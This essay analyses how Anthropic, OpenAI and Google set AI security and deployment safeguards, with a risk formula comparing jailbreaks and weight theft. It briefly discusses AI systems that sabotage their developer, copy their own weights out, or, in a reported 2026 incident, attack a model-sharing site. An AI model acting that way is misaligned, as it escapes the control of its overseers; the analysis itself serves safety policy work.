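Anthropic first had to apply the new system to a model whose level of danger was uncertain in May 2025. It had concluded that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was far enough below the weapons threshold to need only ASL-2 protection, although it did better than earlier models on some test tasks related to biological weapons. After launching Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic decided to put ASL-3 protection on its next, most advanced model even if it had not established that the model needed it. It wanted the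 safeguards working before they were necessary, and it wanted to start learning from their errors.

That model, Claude Opus 4, did clearly better than its predecessor on several of the tests, including tasks on obtaining viruses. Some of the outside experts who tested it reported that it behaved differently in kind from any model they had tried before. Anthropic could not say whether the model had crossed the threshold. It applied both ASL-3 standards and said it might return to ASL-2 if further testing showed the model was safe enough. Every earlier Anthropic model had run under ASL-2, according to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*.

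Anthropic called this a precaution, but its own rules gave it little choice. It had to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was sufficiently far below it. Because the weapons threshold required both standards, doubt about that one ability meant upgrading both, and the freedom to upgrade only one did not affect the decision.

At the same time as Opus 4, Anthropic released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, under ASL-2. Filters are easy to apply to one model and not to another, so Anthropic could use the new classifiers on Opus 4 without imposing them on Sonnet 4 customers. But several of the new security measures, such as a rule that company laptops can run only approved software, protect every model the company owns, so Sonnet 4 presumably benefited from much of the ASL-3 security while carrying an ASL-2 label.

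The two standards would probably also separate if Anthropic reversed its decision. Removing a classifier saves computing and avoids refusing some honest customers. Anthropic would gain much less from removing a rule that two people must approve access to the weights, particularly when it expects its next model to need that rule.

### Harder to explain, and easier to game?

"This is an ASL-3 model" is easier to understand than a list of standards for several abilities. Even Anthropic kept using the shorter form after it redefined ASL, describing each of the two Claude 4 models as released under a single level.

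The confusion caused a public argument within days of the Opus 4 launch. The post *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* criticized the company for releasing an ASL-3 model without publicly defining ASL-4. In 2023 Anthropic had promised to define the tests for ASL-4 before it trained an ASL-3 model. A reply defending the company pointed out that its policy contained two thresholds with a 4 in their names.

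Both sides were partly right. Anthropic had described the abilities that would take a model beyond ASL-3, but not the ASL-4 safeguards. One of the two thresholds, automating an entry-level researcher, required only ASL-3 security even though its name included a 4. Anthropic had also dropped the 2023 promise in March 2025, arguing that dangerous abilities do not naturally arrive in numbered groups.

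The argument shows that the change had a drawback, but it is weak evidence for going back to a single level. A single number is easy to repeat because it leaves out details a careful reader would want, such as which protection is missing and what it is for. Naming the danger may be a better solution. In 2026, Anthropic described Claude Sonnet 5.5 as having the same chemical and biological misuse protections as Claude Opus 5, without giving a safety level. Readers can learn from this description what the safeguards are meant to stop, but not how well the company guards the model's weights.

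A more serious worry is that a company will work on whichever standard is easier to meet and present the result as progress on safety. Under a single level, it cannot claim ASL-3 until it has finished both halves, but under two standards it can truthfully announce that it has met the ASL-3 Deployment Standard while its weights remain easy to steal. Outsiders can test a product's filters by attacking them, but they cannot test the company's security by trying to steal the model. Customers would therefore see the better filters but not the weak security.

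Anthropic decided in advance which standards each threshold required, which partly guarded against substituting one standard for the other where it had committed to both. It also had to write a separate report on each required standard, get it approved by its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy, and review the approval at least once a year. Google's 2024 framework assigned no levels to capabilities, so it lacked the most important of these safeguards, the advance decision about which standards to require.

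A commitment is only useful if the company does not change it when it comes due. Anthropic widened the ASL-3 Security Standard's exclusion for insiders on May 14, 2025, shortly before announcing that it had met the standard. The earlier version excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

Anthropic justified the change with an argument specific to the security track. It was worried about weapons scenarios in which many people had access to a model without safeguards, and it thought a universal jailbreak was more likely to cause that than theft. It reasoned that few employees would be able to steal the model, so they added little to the risk. This is a sensible way to allocate effort between the tracks, but a single employee who posted the weights online could give many people an unguarded model. The timing also makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether Anthropic had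 improved its analysis or found the old requirement too difficult.

The 2023 package applied every ASL-3 measure to every ASL-3 model, which protected against mistakes about where the danger would come from. With two separate standards, if a company misjudges the danger and raises only the wrong standard, the model lacks measures it needs.

For example, Anthropic raised only the security standard at the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher. In the notes to version 2.2, it explained that the main danger at this threshold was that an AI system might sabotage the company from within, which generally did not depend on stolen weights. This danger comes from neither thieves nor customers, so the affirmative case had to address it, while the stricter security standard addressed a lesser danger.

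## A simple model for deciding which standard should be stricter

To avoid raising the wrong standard, a company has to judge where harm is most likely to come from. A rough calculation can help. The numbers will mostly be guesses, but writing them down lets the company see which ones its decision depends on.

### From harm back to access

A model adds to a harm only if someone wants to cause that harm, gains uplift from the model (can do more with it than without it) and has access to it. A state weapons laboratory may have access to a model that explains undergraduate chemistry but gain nothing from it. A lone extremist could gain a great deal from a model but have no access, because the product refuses to help and they cannot get the weights.

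Unless the developer publishes the weights, an outsider who wants to misuse a model must either get past the product's safeguards or steal the weights. Security should therefore be strong enough to stop the most capable attacker who would gain from having the weights. Stopping weaker attackers helps little if a stronger one who wants the model can still take it, and protection against attackers with no use for the model is wasted. Deployment safeguards should be stricter when more people would misuse the product or when each breach would do more harm.

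A company can easily apply the security rule too narrowly, because thieves may not care about the capability that crossed the threshold. Banerjee's post on why anyone would steal weights lists other motives, such as selling them to another government, speeding up one's own AI research, or publishing them out of a belief in open software. Someone who steals a model for its programming ability also gets any information about viruses it contains.

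### Counting harmful accesses

A one-line formula combines the two routes:

harmful accesses per year = N × p + q × M

N is the number of people who would try to misuse the product in a year, and p is the share of them who get past its safeguards. The chance that someone steals the weights and spreads them in that year is q, and M is the number of would-be misusers the leak reaches.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that N and M are both 1,000. The company can improve its filters or its security.

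| Upgrade | Accesses before | Accesses after | Accesses removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters: p falls from 20% to 1% | 200 | 10 | 190 |
| Security: q falls from 0.1% to 0.02% | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The filters prevent more than 200 times as many harmful accesses. Theft accounted for only one access a year to begin with, so even perfect security could not have prevented more than one a year.

Suppose the chance of theft is really 5 percent. Theft then accounts for 50 accesses a year, and the product accounts for the 10 that remain after the filter upgrade. Perfect filters would reduce the total only from 60 to 50, while security that cut the chance of theft to 1 percent would reduce it to 20.

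The two routes contribute equally when N × p equals q × M, or when p equals q if N and M are the same. A company that keeps improving only its filters will eventually push p below q. After that, most of the remaining risk is theft, which the filters cannot reduce. The reverse happens to a company that improves only its security. The standards can differ, but if the gap grows too wide, attackers use the weaker route and further work on the stronger one achieves little.

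N and M can differ. A leaked model has no accounts to close and nobody monitoring its use, so it may attract people who would never risk misusing the product. If the leak reached 10,000 people instead of 1,000, a q of 0.1 percent would do as much harm as a p of 1 percent.

On the other hand, whoever gets the weights has to pay to run them. In an example from *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the computing used to train models stays at about GPT-4's level while the computing used to run them grows a hundredfold. Running the stolen model at the scale of a leading product would then cost a thief much more than the theft had saved in training. This limits what a criminal group could do with the weights, but matters less for one person who needs a few hundred answers and can rent the hardware.

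### When one thief outweighs a thousand customers

So far, the formula treats all access as equally harmful. That is reasonable if a leak mainly gives more novices access, but a foreign intelligence service with its own data centers might do far more harm with a model than any customer could.

Such a thief would probably keep the weights to itself. Banerjee points out that publishing them would harm the thief diplomatically, and that the developer could identify its own model, for instance by training it to respond to a secret passphrase. M then no longer applies, and the theft route contributes q × H, where H is the harm the thief does as a multiple of the harm one ordinary misuser does.

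Consider two upgrades, again with invented numbers. Better filters cut p from 20 to 1 percent, and better security cuts q from 5 to 1 percent. If the danger is a public leak reaching 1,000 ordinary people, the filters remove 190 units of harm and the security removes 40. If the danger is a single thief who does as much harm as 10,000 ordinary misusers, the filters still remove 190, but the security removes 400.

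The ranking reverses once the thief does more harm than 4,750 ordinary misusers. If better security had instead cut the chance of theft from 0.1 percent to 0.02 percent, the threshold would have been 237,500 misusers. The company therefore needs to think that a theft is both very harmful and reasonably likely before it puts security first.

These two judgments are linked because a state that expects to gain more from a model will try harder to steal it. If a company estimates q from the attacks it has seen so far and then trains a much more valuable model, its estimate will be too low.

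### A leak lasts, and a jailbreak need not

Because the formula covers a single year, it hides the fact that a developer can patch a jailbreak but cannot recall stolen weights.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) simulates how much time a developer has to fix a jailbreak. The scenario involves novices who need months of a model's help to cause a large-scale disaster. A universal jailbreak suddenly makes all the safeguards useless, and the risk climbs quickly but takes three months to pass the acceptable limit. The hypothetical developer has promised to fix the safeguards or restrict access within one month, so it acts in time. The researchers chose the parameters for illustration and acknowledge that the argument is hard to make where a few answers are enough to cause serious harm.

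After a theft, the developer cannot use that kind of deadline. Let L be the number of years for which a leaked model gives people something they could not get elsewhere. Theft then adds q × M × L expected years of harmful access. If q is 1 percent and M is 1,000, that is 10 years for a leak that matters for one year and 50 for one that matters for five. If N and M are equal, the break-even point becomes p = q × L. For a leak that matters for five years, the developer would need to keep the yearly chance of theft to a fifth of the share of misusers who beat its filters.

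However, L may be short. For several years, the best closed models have been about six months ahead of the best open-weight model, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*. If that continues, and open-weight developers don't hold back the capability in question, a stolen model matters for about half a year, which would halve the theft term compared with the one-year formula. The irreversibility argument is therefore strongest for capabilities that nobody else is about to release, and for models so far ahead that a thief could do lasting damage within months.

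Irreversibility also affects how a company should handle its own mistakes. A company that overestimates its filters will probably find out when testers or customers find a jailbreak, and it can then correct both the filters and its estimate of p. It may not learn that it overestimated its security until after it has lost the weights, if it learns at all. A company that is very unsure about both numbers therefore has reason to lean toward stricter security.

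Another reason is that security takes longer to improve than deployment safeguards. Anthropic retrains its classifiers within days or weeks. RAND argued in 2024 that companies would have to start investing immediately to have enough security for models a few years away. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) estimated that moving from level 3 to level 5 on a version of RAND's scale would take about 12 months even as a top government priority. A company deciding on security today should therefore use the q it expects when its next models arrive.

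### Costs, and what rivals already offer

The break-even rule identifies the larger risk, but not the best way to spend money. In the example with a 5 percent chance of theft, cutting q to 1 percent removes 40 accesses, while cutting p from 1 to 0.5 percent removes 5. If the security upgrade costs ten times as much as the filter upgrade, the filters remove more harm per dollar, and the company should improve them first. After that, only 5 accesses remain through the product, so the company has to pay for security to reduce harm much further.

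Some of the burden of deployment safeguards falls on users. Anthropic's early classifiers, for example, raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or 3,800 more refusals for every million ordinary requests. Security measures mostly burden the company's researchers, who wait for approvals and lose direct access to the weights. The public sees less of this burden, but Google's framework cites "costs to innovation" as a reason against higher security levels for several capabilities.

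Rivals also affect how much each standard achieves. If another company sells an equally capable model with weak filters, misusers will use that model instead, so N × p overstates how much harm stricter filters at the first company prevent. Google similarly says that its recommended security levels will be of limited use to society unless the entire field adopts them.

Google's point correctly describes what one company can achieve, but it is a risky basis for policy. If every company lowers its standards because its rivals' standards are low, they will all end up near the weakest standard. A company can avoid part of this problem by planning its security for the capabilities that only it will have, because a rival's leak could not make that security irrelevant.

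### Published estimates of the two risks

Researchers have estimated parts of the formula, mostly on the product side. Anthropic's tests measured how often jailbreak attempts succeed, but p is the share of people who succeed. Machine-written prompts got past Anthropic's classifiers 4.4 percent of the time. If each attempt independently had that chance, a person who tried 50 prompts would succeed at least once about 89 percent of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and the developer may ban the account before the fiftieth, so the true p could be far lower. To measure it, a developer would have to study people who keep trying.

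The chance of theft is harder to estimate because there were no publicly confirmed thefts of model weights as of December 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). This is weak evidence that the chance is low. At a 2025 meeting of about fifty experts, summarized in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026), participants worried that AI companies took a long time to detect intruders and had limited ability to monitor their own systems.

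The thief could also be an AI system. In July 2026, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). That September, 14 forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a 7 percent chance that someone would confirm by the end of the year that the attack had taken OpenAI weights.

In December 2024, the median forecast on another Metaculus question was a 65 percent chance that the weights of some frontier company's model would be stolen or leaked before 2030. That is about 19 percent a year for the whole industry, or about 4 percent a year for each of five equally vulnerable companies. Only six people had made forecasts, and the question covered thefts in which the thieves keep the weights as well as public leaks, so this figure is a rough upper estimate of q in the original formula. An earlier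 question, *Will the weights of the 175B parameter model be made publicly available* (2022), covered a public leak of a single model within about eight months. Its 57 forecasters gave that a 1 percent chance, and it did not happen.

Even good security can leave q high if the attacker is persistent. Dean defined each security level as a 95 percent chance of resisting the matching attacker for two months. An attacker who tried every two months, with an independent 5 percent chance of success each time, would have about a 26 percent chance of succeeding within a year.

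Published risk models resemble the formula but mostly focus on the product. The safety case with the simulated jailbreak multiplies the number of attempts by their chance of success and the damage from each success. It treats safeguards as a delay, adding the time a novice spends on jailbreaking to the time the project would otherwise take. It also assumes that no outsider is likely to be both willing and able to remove the safeguards, which effectively sets q to zero.

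*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimated that AI raised the risk in seven of nine hacking scenarios. The increase came from the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage from each attack, and no one factor dominated. That supports weighting accesses by harm instead of just counting them. The researchers advised against using their exact figures for decisions.

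Forecasts of epidemics cover both routes but don't separate them. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 percent. The estimate rose to 1.25 percent if AI let half of non-experts make influenza virus. It fell to 0.4 percent if, in addition, companies kept weights closed and guarded against jailbreaks, and governments required DNA suppliers to screen orders. Because the experts judged these measures together, we can't tell from their answers how much of the drop came from security.

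The most similar published formula is in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026). It multiplies the number of attacks by the chance of success and the harm per success, then adjusts the result for how the developer releases the model. The adjustment varies by attacker and includes a separate term for leakage, much like q × M. The paper assumes that limiting a model to vetted customers reduces its exposure to amateurs to 0.1 percent of what it would be under a public release. For the most capable state attackers, it assumes 9 percent, because a state can pose as a legitimate customer.

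For a model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, they estimate extra harm of about $68 billion a year from public access, $136 billion from open weights, $0.32 billion from vetted access, and less than $0.01 billion if the developer keeps the model for internal use. They say the adjustments are their own unsourced assumptions and that audits should check them.

The internal-use figure implies very strong security. If a public leak did as much harm as an open-weight release, the chance of a leak would have to be below about 1 in 13,000 a year. If the annual chance of theft were instead 4 percent, a rough figure derived from the Metaculus forecast, and thieves published only one in ten stolen models, the expected harm would be about $0.5 billion a year, more than the researchers attribute to vetted access.

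## AI that automates AI research: the case for stricter security

A company has good reason to make its security stricter than its filters when one thief could do more harm with a model than all its customers combined. The clearest example is a model that can do AI research, because a thief can use it to build a better model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all set a security requirement for models with this ability, but none set a misuse standard for it like the one for weapons.

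### Why theft is the bigger worry

Suppose a leading company is a year ahead of a rival and both improve their models at the same speed. A rival that steals the leader's weights gains one year. Suppose instead that the leader's model is good enough at research to double the leader's speed. Without a theft, the rival falls two years behind after twelve months and three years behind after twenty-four, measured in years of progress at the original speed. If the rival steals the weights at the start and gets the same speedup from them, it stays level with the leader, so the theft is worth two years of progress after the first year and three after the second.

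These numbers are invented, and they depend heavily on the rival getting the full benefit of the stolen weights. A company's research speed also depends on its software, staff and computers. If the weights make the rival only 1.5 times as fast, the theft is worth 1.5 years after the first year and two years after the second.

The benefit of stealing a model that automates AI research can also outlast the model itself. Stolen weights that help novices with weapons matter less once open-weight models give the same help, but a thief who has used a research model for six months keeps whatever it built in that time.

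Filters are a poor defense here because a rival's request to make a training program run faster looks the same as a university's. No single answer is dangerous, and the harm would come from a very large amount of ordinary engineering work. A rival or a state could rent the model instead of stealing it, but the developer would then control the price and volume and could close the account. The renter also wouldn't get the weights, which a thief could train further. A developer that finds even renting too risky can decline to sell access instead of building a better filter.

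### Three frameworks, three reasons

| Framework | Research ability | Security | Other safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (May 2025) | Automates an entry-level researcher | ASL-3 | Argument that risks from misaligned models are acceptable |
| | Dramatically speeds up AI progress | At least ASL-4 | The same argument expected |
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | High: like giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | High security controls | None |
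| | Critical: fully automated AI research | Not yet specified | Halt development until specified |
| Google, version 3.1 (April 2026) | Has substantially sped up AI progress | SL3 | Safety case before outside release and high-risk internal use |
| | Automates any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | SL4 | The same safety case |

Google recommends SL2+ for all of its misuse thresholds and asks for SL3 or SL4 only for models that can automate AI research. A thief could use such a model to develop stronger models and other dangerous abilities, which Google thinks could have long-lasting effects on society's ability to govern AI. Once AI research is fully automated, anyone with enough computing power could soon reach abilities far beyond those in the rest of the framework, so Google considers SL4 worth its "substantial innovation costs" at that stage.

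SL3, the lower of Google's two recommendations, is harder to defend. It is not meant to stop state agencies, yet the thieves with enough computing power to exploit a research model are mostly states and large companies. Google stopped at SL3 because it expects the speed-up to come from whole systems of models built into a company's workflows, which would make the weights alone worth less. But a rival AI company has its own workflows and might rebuild much of the system. SL3 still helps prevent one important kind of theft, in which an employee or criminal group steals the weights and sells them to someone with enough computing power to use them.

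Google also requires deployment safeguards at these thresholds. They include measures against large-scale misuse, but their main purpose is to control a misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend. Google's examples are monitoring, audits, alignment training and limits on what the model can access.

OpenAI wants significant progress on safety research and security when a model reaches the High threshold, because it expects to need very large investments in both by the time a model reaches Critical. One sign that a model has reached Critical is that a generation of improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and that this pace lasts for several months.

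For a model that reaches High in hacking, OpenAI requires security controls, misuse safeguards before outside release, and misalignment safeguards before large-scale internal use. For a model that reaches High in AI research, it requires only security controls. A critical post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, tentatively suggested that using a research-capable model inside the company should also trigger the misalignment safeguards. That could still happen if a model that is High in any area can also carry out long sequences of harmful actions without direction, because OpenAI lists requiring a report on misalignment as a potential response.

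The same post found OpenAI's security controls impossible to evaluate. They are mostly principles, such as giving each person no more access than their job requires, and OpenAI did not say which attackers the controls should stop. Its High security controls therefore have no clear place on RAND's scale.

### What Anthropic's security requirement was for

Anthropic's main worry at the entry-level threshold was sabotage by its own AI systems, not theft, so its security requirement there needs another explanation.

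The requirement may have been meant partly as preparation for the next threshold, dramatic acceleration, which required security that could stop states. A company already at ASL-3 would have less left to do. But the weapons threshold also required ASL-3 security, and Anthropic had applied that standard to its most capable model by the end of May 2025, so the research threshold required no additional security for that model.

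Security controls can also restrain the model itself. A limit on outgoing data slows an AI system that tries to copy its own weights to another computer, just as it slows a human thief. Google gives this as a reason for its security levels. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists model weight security among the measures that block harmful actions during internal use, along with isolated test environments and reviews of code changes.

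This covers only part of the sabotage problem, because a misaligned system could secretly skew its successor's training without copying anything outside the company. Anthropic left that case to its separate argument about misalignment, which was to draw on evidence about the model's abilities, its alignment, and safeguards such as monitoring. Theft became the stronger reason for stricter security at the next threshold, where a state with its own data centers would have the most to gain.

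### The threshold Anthropic met in November 2026

Anthropic has since replaced both research thresholds with one. Under version 3.4 of its policy, in force since July 8, 2026, Anthropic can meet the threshold in either of two ways. One is that its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which requires all of the following:

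- Anthropic observes or expects progress in overall AI abilities at double the earlier rate, compared both with what it would expect without significant help from AI and with the fastest extended progress it has seen without that help.
- Automation of research or engineering could plausibly account for much of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing.
- Continuing the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

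Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. If a normal year multiplies the effective scale of training by 9, a year at double the rate multiplies it by 81. Doubling each researcher's productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress, because computing power and other inputs would still limit it.

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic stated in an amended filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares this filing with the version from eight days earlier, in which Anthropic wrote only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Anthropic based the new finding on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The day before the amended filing, it had published a safety document for its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2,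 saying it did not think the model had met the threshold but was uncertain. Both statements can be true because the policy allows Anthropic to count expected progress.

Counting expected progress is sensible for a security decision because benchmarks show faster progress only after the research behind it has happened, and a company that waits for them may protect the weights too late. But including expected progress also makes the finding hard for outsiders to check. Anthropic did not say which future models it meant or how much acceleration it expected from them.

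The best outside evidence comes from METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic's own index of benchmarks gave 1.9, and adding other developers' models to the data lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration.

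METR had already doubted Anthropic's August assessment, which put the acceleration below a factor of 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private version of Anthropic's report, and that most of the relevant researchers at both organizations still leaned toward thinking the threshold had not been crossed in July.

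Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could speed up other AI developers. The same concern justifies strict security for a research model, but the redactions limit what the public can learn about whether the model needs that security.

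The old and new thresholds differ in wording, so Anthropic's finding does not show that it would have needed ASL-4 security under version 2.2. The closest old threshold was about the rate of "effective scaling", while the new one is about overall abilities, has two baselines, and includes expected progress. The entry-level researcher threshold has no direct successor. Sabotage, which it was partly meant to address, is now covered by a separate threshold for AI systems that a company relies on heavily and that could plausibly do lasting damage if they turned against it.

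The three companies' rules also call for different levels of security on the same evidence. A doubling of progress caused mostly by AI would probably meet Google's lower research threshold, for which Google recommends SL3. It would fall well short of the fivefold speed-up in OpenAI's Critical threshold, so OpenAI would probably require only its High security controls. Anthropic recommends something close to SL4.

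### Anthropic's security today

Anthropic recommends that every frontier developer at this threshold make a strong argument that neither its products nor the theft of its weights will make anyone, including teams backed by leading states, significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects this to require security roughly in line with SL4. The developer should also account for malicious insiders, including its chief executive.

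Unlike version 2.2, this recommendation covers misuse of the product as well as theft. A customer who could use the model to automate weapons research would be dangerous even without stealing the model. The new threshold is meant to capture automated research in fields such as weapons development, energy and robotics, although Anthropic currently tests only for automated AI research.

Anthropic has not promised to meet this recommendation on its own, because it came to believe that if a careful company paused alone, the least careful ones could set the pace of AI development. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says that at this threshold the company commits to pursuing the relevant goals in its safety roadmap. For security, the main plan is "moonshot" research into unconventional ways of stopping the world's best-resourced attackers. Anthropic also plans to log all critical AI development work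 and use AI to search the logs for security threats and worrying behavior by people or models.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* records that by April 2, 2026 the company had chosen two moonshot projects and begun work on them. Its work on misuse is further along. Anthropic planned to build a world-class internal team for attacking its own safeguards by January 1, 2027, and its *Previous goals* lists that goal as completed on October 6, 2026.

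Outsiders can't learn from either document how secure the weights are now. Anthropic removes details from the public roadmap, partly to avoid revealing its current protections to attackers. The August risk report has an appendix on weight security. According to a blog post on the report's cybersecurity content (rud.is, 2026), concern about AI hacking led to changes in that appendix and throughout the rest of the report. The post also notes that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence, because its best tests had become too easy for the models.

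The firmest public commitment is Anthropic's promise to maintain or improve on its ASL-3 protections, which are near SL3 and do not cover attacks by states that specifically target the company. If its security is still close to that minimum, it is about one RAND level below what Anthropic recommends and lacks protection against the attackers who would gain most from a research model. Anthropic has started moonshot projects, which suggests that it does not yet have the security it thinks is needed against such attackers.

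Anthropic retained some conditional promises. If it has, or will imminently have, a model past the threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument along the lines of its industry recommendations. A company with close rivals will seldom have such evidence. Anthropic must also obtain an outside review of any risk report that covers a model past the threshold and omits important information. Because this requirement applies to specific models and Anthropic's November finding rested on expected progress, the finding alone may not trigger a review. Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications.

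### The cost of strict security when rivals are lax

Google and Anthropic both make SL4 conditional on the whole field adopting it. If several companies have equally good models, a thief needs to steal only one.

Suppose two such companies each face a 20 percent chance of theft in a year, and the thefts are independent. The chance that at least one model gets stolen is 36 percent. If one company cuts its own risk to 4 percent, the combined risk falls to about 23 percent, and if both do, it falls to about 8 percent. With five companies, the combined risk starts at 67 percent, and one company's improvement lowers it only to 61 percent. Thieves may also switch from the more secure company to a less secure one, which would reduce the benefit further.

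The argument is therefore strong when many companies have similar models and weak when one is clearly ahead. Automating AI research is the capability most likely to produce a clear leader, since a company whose models speed up its research will pull away from rivals without such models. Controls that keep a company's own AI from copying itself are also useful however badly other companies guard their weights.

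Strict security also slows research, and at this threshold it slows the AI systems doing the research as well as the human researchers. A rule that two people must approve each use of the weights is a nuisance when a researcher asks a few times a day. If thousands of AI agents ask around the clock, the rule would either stop the work or turn into a formality. Under Anthropic's plan, AI would read the logs and keep up with the volume, but the company would then depend on AI to catch misbehaving AI.

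How much this slowdown matters depends on how much AI has sped up the work. If AI had doubled a company's pace and strict security then cut that pace by a tenth, the company would still move at 1.8 times its original pace. A rival with the same models and no such rules would move at twice the original pace and, over a year, gain about two and a half months of ordinary progress on the company. That would matter in a close race, but it is much less than the two years the thief gained in the earlier example.

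## Weapons help for novices and mass manipulation: the case for stricter deployment safeguards

A model that helps amateurs make weapons poses nearly the opposite problem to one that automates AI research. The people who gain most from it have little money and no hacking team, so hardly any of them could steal the weights. But all of them can open an account, and there may be many of them. The developer therefore has good reason to put most of its effort into deployment safeguards.

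Filters also suit this danger better than they suit AI research. Questions about growing a dangerous virus make up a small, recognizable part of biology, and a novice has to ask many of them. If a classifier misses half of all dangerous questions, and the misses are independent, someone who asks 20 of them has about a one in a million chance of never triggering it. This calculation fails for a universal jailbreak, because the same trick hides all 20 questions.

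Stricter security does little to stop novices from stealing a model, since even RAND's SL1 should stop a thief with a budget of $1,000. It matters if someone more capable steals the model and gives novices access.

### Three rules for the same novice

All three companies have a threshold for this kind of help, and all three attach requirements on both tracks.

| Framework | Who gets the help | Compared with | Security | Deployment |
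|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, version 3.1 | People or groups with low to medium resources | A world without generative AI | SL2+ | Safety case before outside release |
| OpenAI, version 2, High | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Tools available in 2021 | High security controls | High misuse safeguards before outside release |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | People with a basic science or engineering background | Online resources of 2023 | ASL-3 | ASL-3 |

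The old baselines make the thresholds stricter. If each company compared its new model with the previous year's models, each improvement might look small, and no model would ever cross a threshold. Anthropic also assumed that the would-be attacker has funding and up to a year to work.

Of the three, only Google explains in its framework why this threshold needs less security than others. Google says the people who would gain most are "unlikely to pose a substantial exfiltration threat" of the kind that RAND's OC3 attackers pose. It also gives a reason for more security, which is that a leak could do great damage because defenses against some of these weapons are hard to build.

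Anthropic justified strict safeguards in general by arguing that a model's ability to help novices with weapons could greatly increase the number of people able to cause a disaster, and that it saw no clear reason to expect defenses to improve enough to compensate. That is a good argument for strong filters, but it doesn't explain why the security standard had to rise by the same step. OpenAI was similarly concerned about more frequent terrorist attacks with known biological or chemical agents.

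Google also has a lower weapons threshold, for models that create a material risk of "significant but not severe" harm. A model that reaches it goes through the deployment process, including a review before release, but Google requires a safety case only at the higher threshold. Google must still judge the model's security adequate, but it recommends no particular security level. This is the closest any of the three frameworks comes to tightening deployment alone. However, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a GovAI researcher, points out that Google does not explain how significant harm differs from severe harm in practice.

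### Why Google raised its security recommendation

Earlier versions of Google's framework recommended SL2 for misuse, according to the same post. Google raised this to SL2+ in April 2026. The only reason it listed for the change was protection against non-state attackers and insiders.

That reason does not fit well with the one in Google's weapons table. If the people the model would help cannot steal it, SL2 should have been enough. The extra measures make more sense if Google was worried that an employee or criminal group might steal the weights for some other purpose and then sell or publish them. Another possible explanation is that AI tools had made poorly funded hackers more dangerous, which would weaken the claim that novices cannot steal a model. Google mentions neither explanation.

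Google also allows itself to use less security than it recommends if it judges that the benefits of publishing a model's weights outweigh the risks. Publishing the weights of a model past the weapons threshold would remove both the security and the deployment protections. It is hard to see how the benefits could outweigh the risks in that case unless equally capable open-weight models already existed.

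### Anthropic's exclusion of insiders

On May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed its promise about insiders, eight days before it activated ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4. Google added measures against insiders eleven months later.

A rewritten footnote in the Anthropic policy limited the standard's coverage of employees to "basic" insider risk. Anyone who had permanent access to systems that process the weights, or could request temporary access, now counted as a "sophisticated" insider and fell outside the standard. The definition depends only on permissions, regardless of skill, so a junior engineer who could request access would qualify.

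On its website, Anthropic called this a minor revision, but critics disagreed the day after the ASL-3 announcement. Anthropic had not said how many employees could get access or which systems it meant. If the definition included every system that lets a researcher handle the weights without a tightly restricted interface, it might cover a large share of the technical staff.

Critics also argued that the exclusion undermined protection against attackers the standard still covered. Criminal groups often break in by taking over an employee's account. To be highly protected against them, Anthropic would have to limit the damage such an account could do, which requires many of the same controls as protecting against the employee. Employees who know the systems can also judge security by asking how they would steal the weights themselves. If the standard no longer covers that theft, they will find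 it harder to object when it looks easy.

The most serious suspicion was that Anthropic had not met the old standard when it concluded that Opus 4 might need ASL-3 protection. There are innocent explanations, such as that Anthropic might have been relying on temporary measures that met the old standard but cost too much to keep. Outsiders had no way to check whether Anthropic had met the standard.

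Critics also asked whether "insiders" included employees of the cloud companies whose data centers run Anthropic's models. One person at Anthropic replied that their personal impression was that the company was highly protected against partner employees who could physically reach the machines but had no authorized access to the weights.

### Testing Anthropic's reason

One critic partly sympathized with Anthropic's justification that a universal jailbreak was more likely than theft to give many people a model without safeguards. The critic objected more strongly to using the same security standard for models that automate research.

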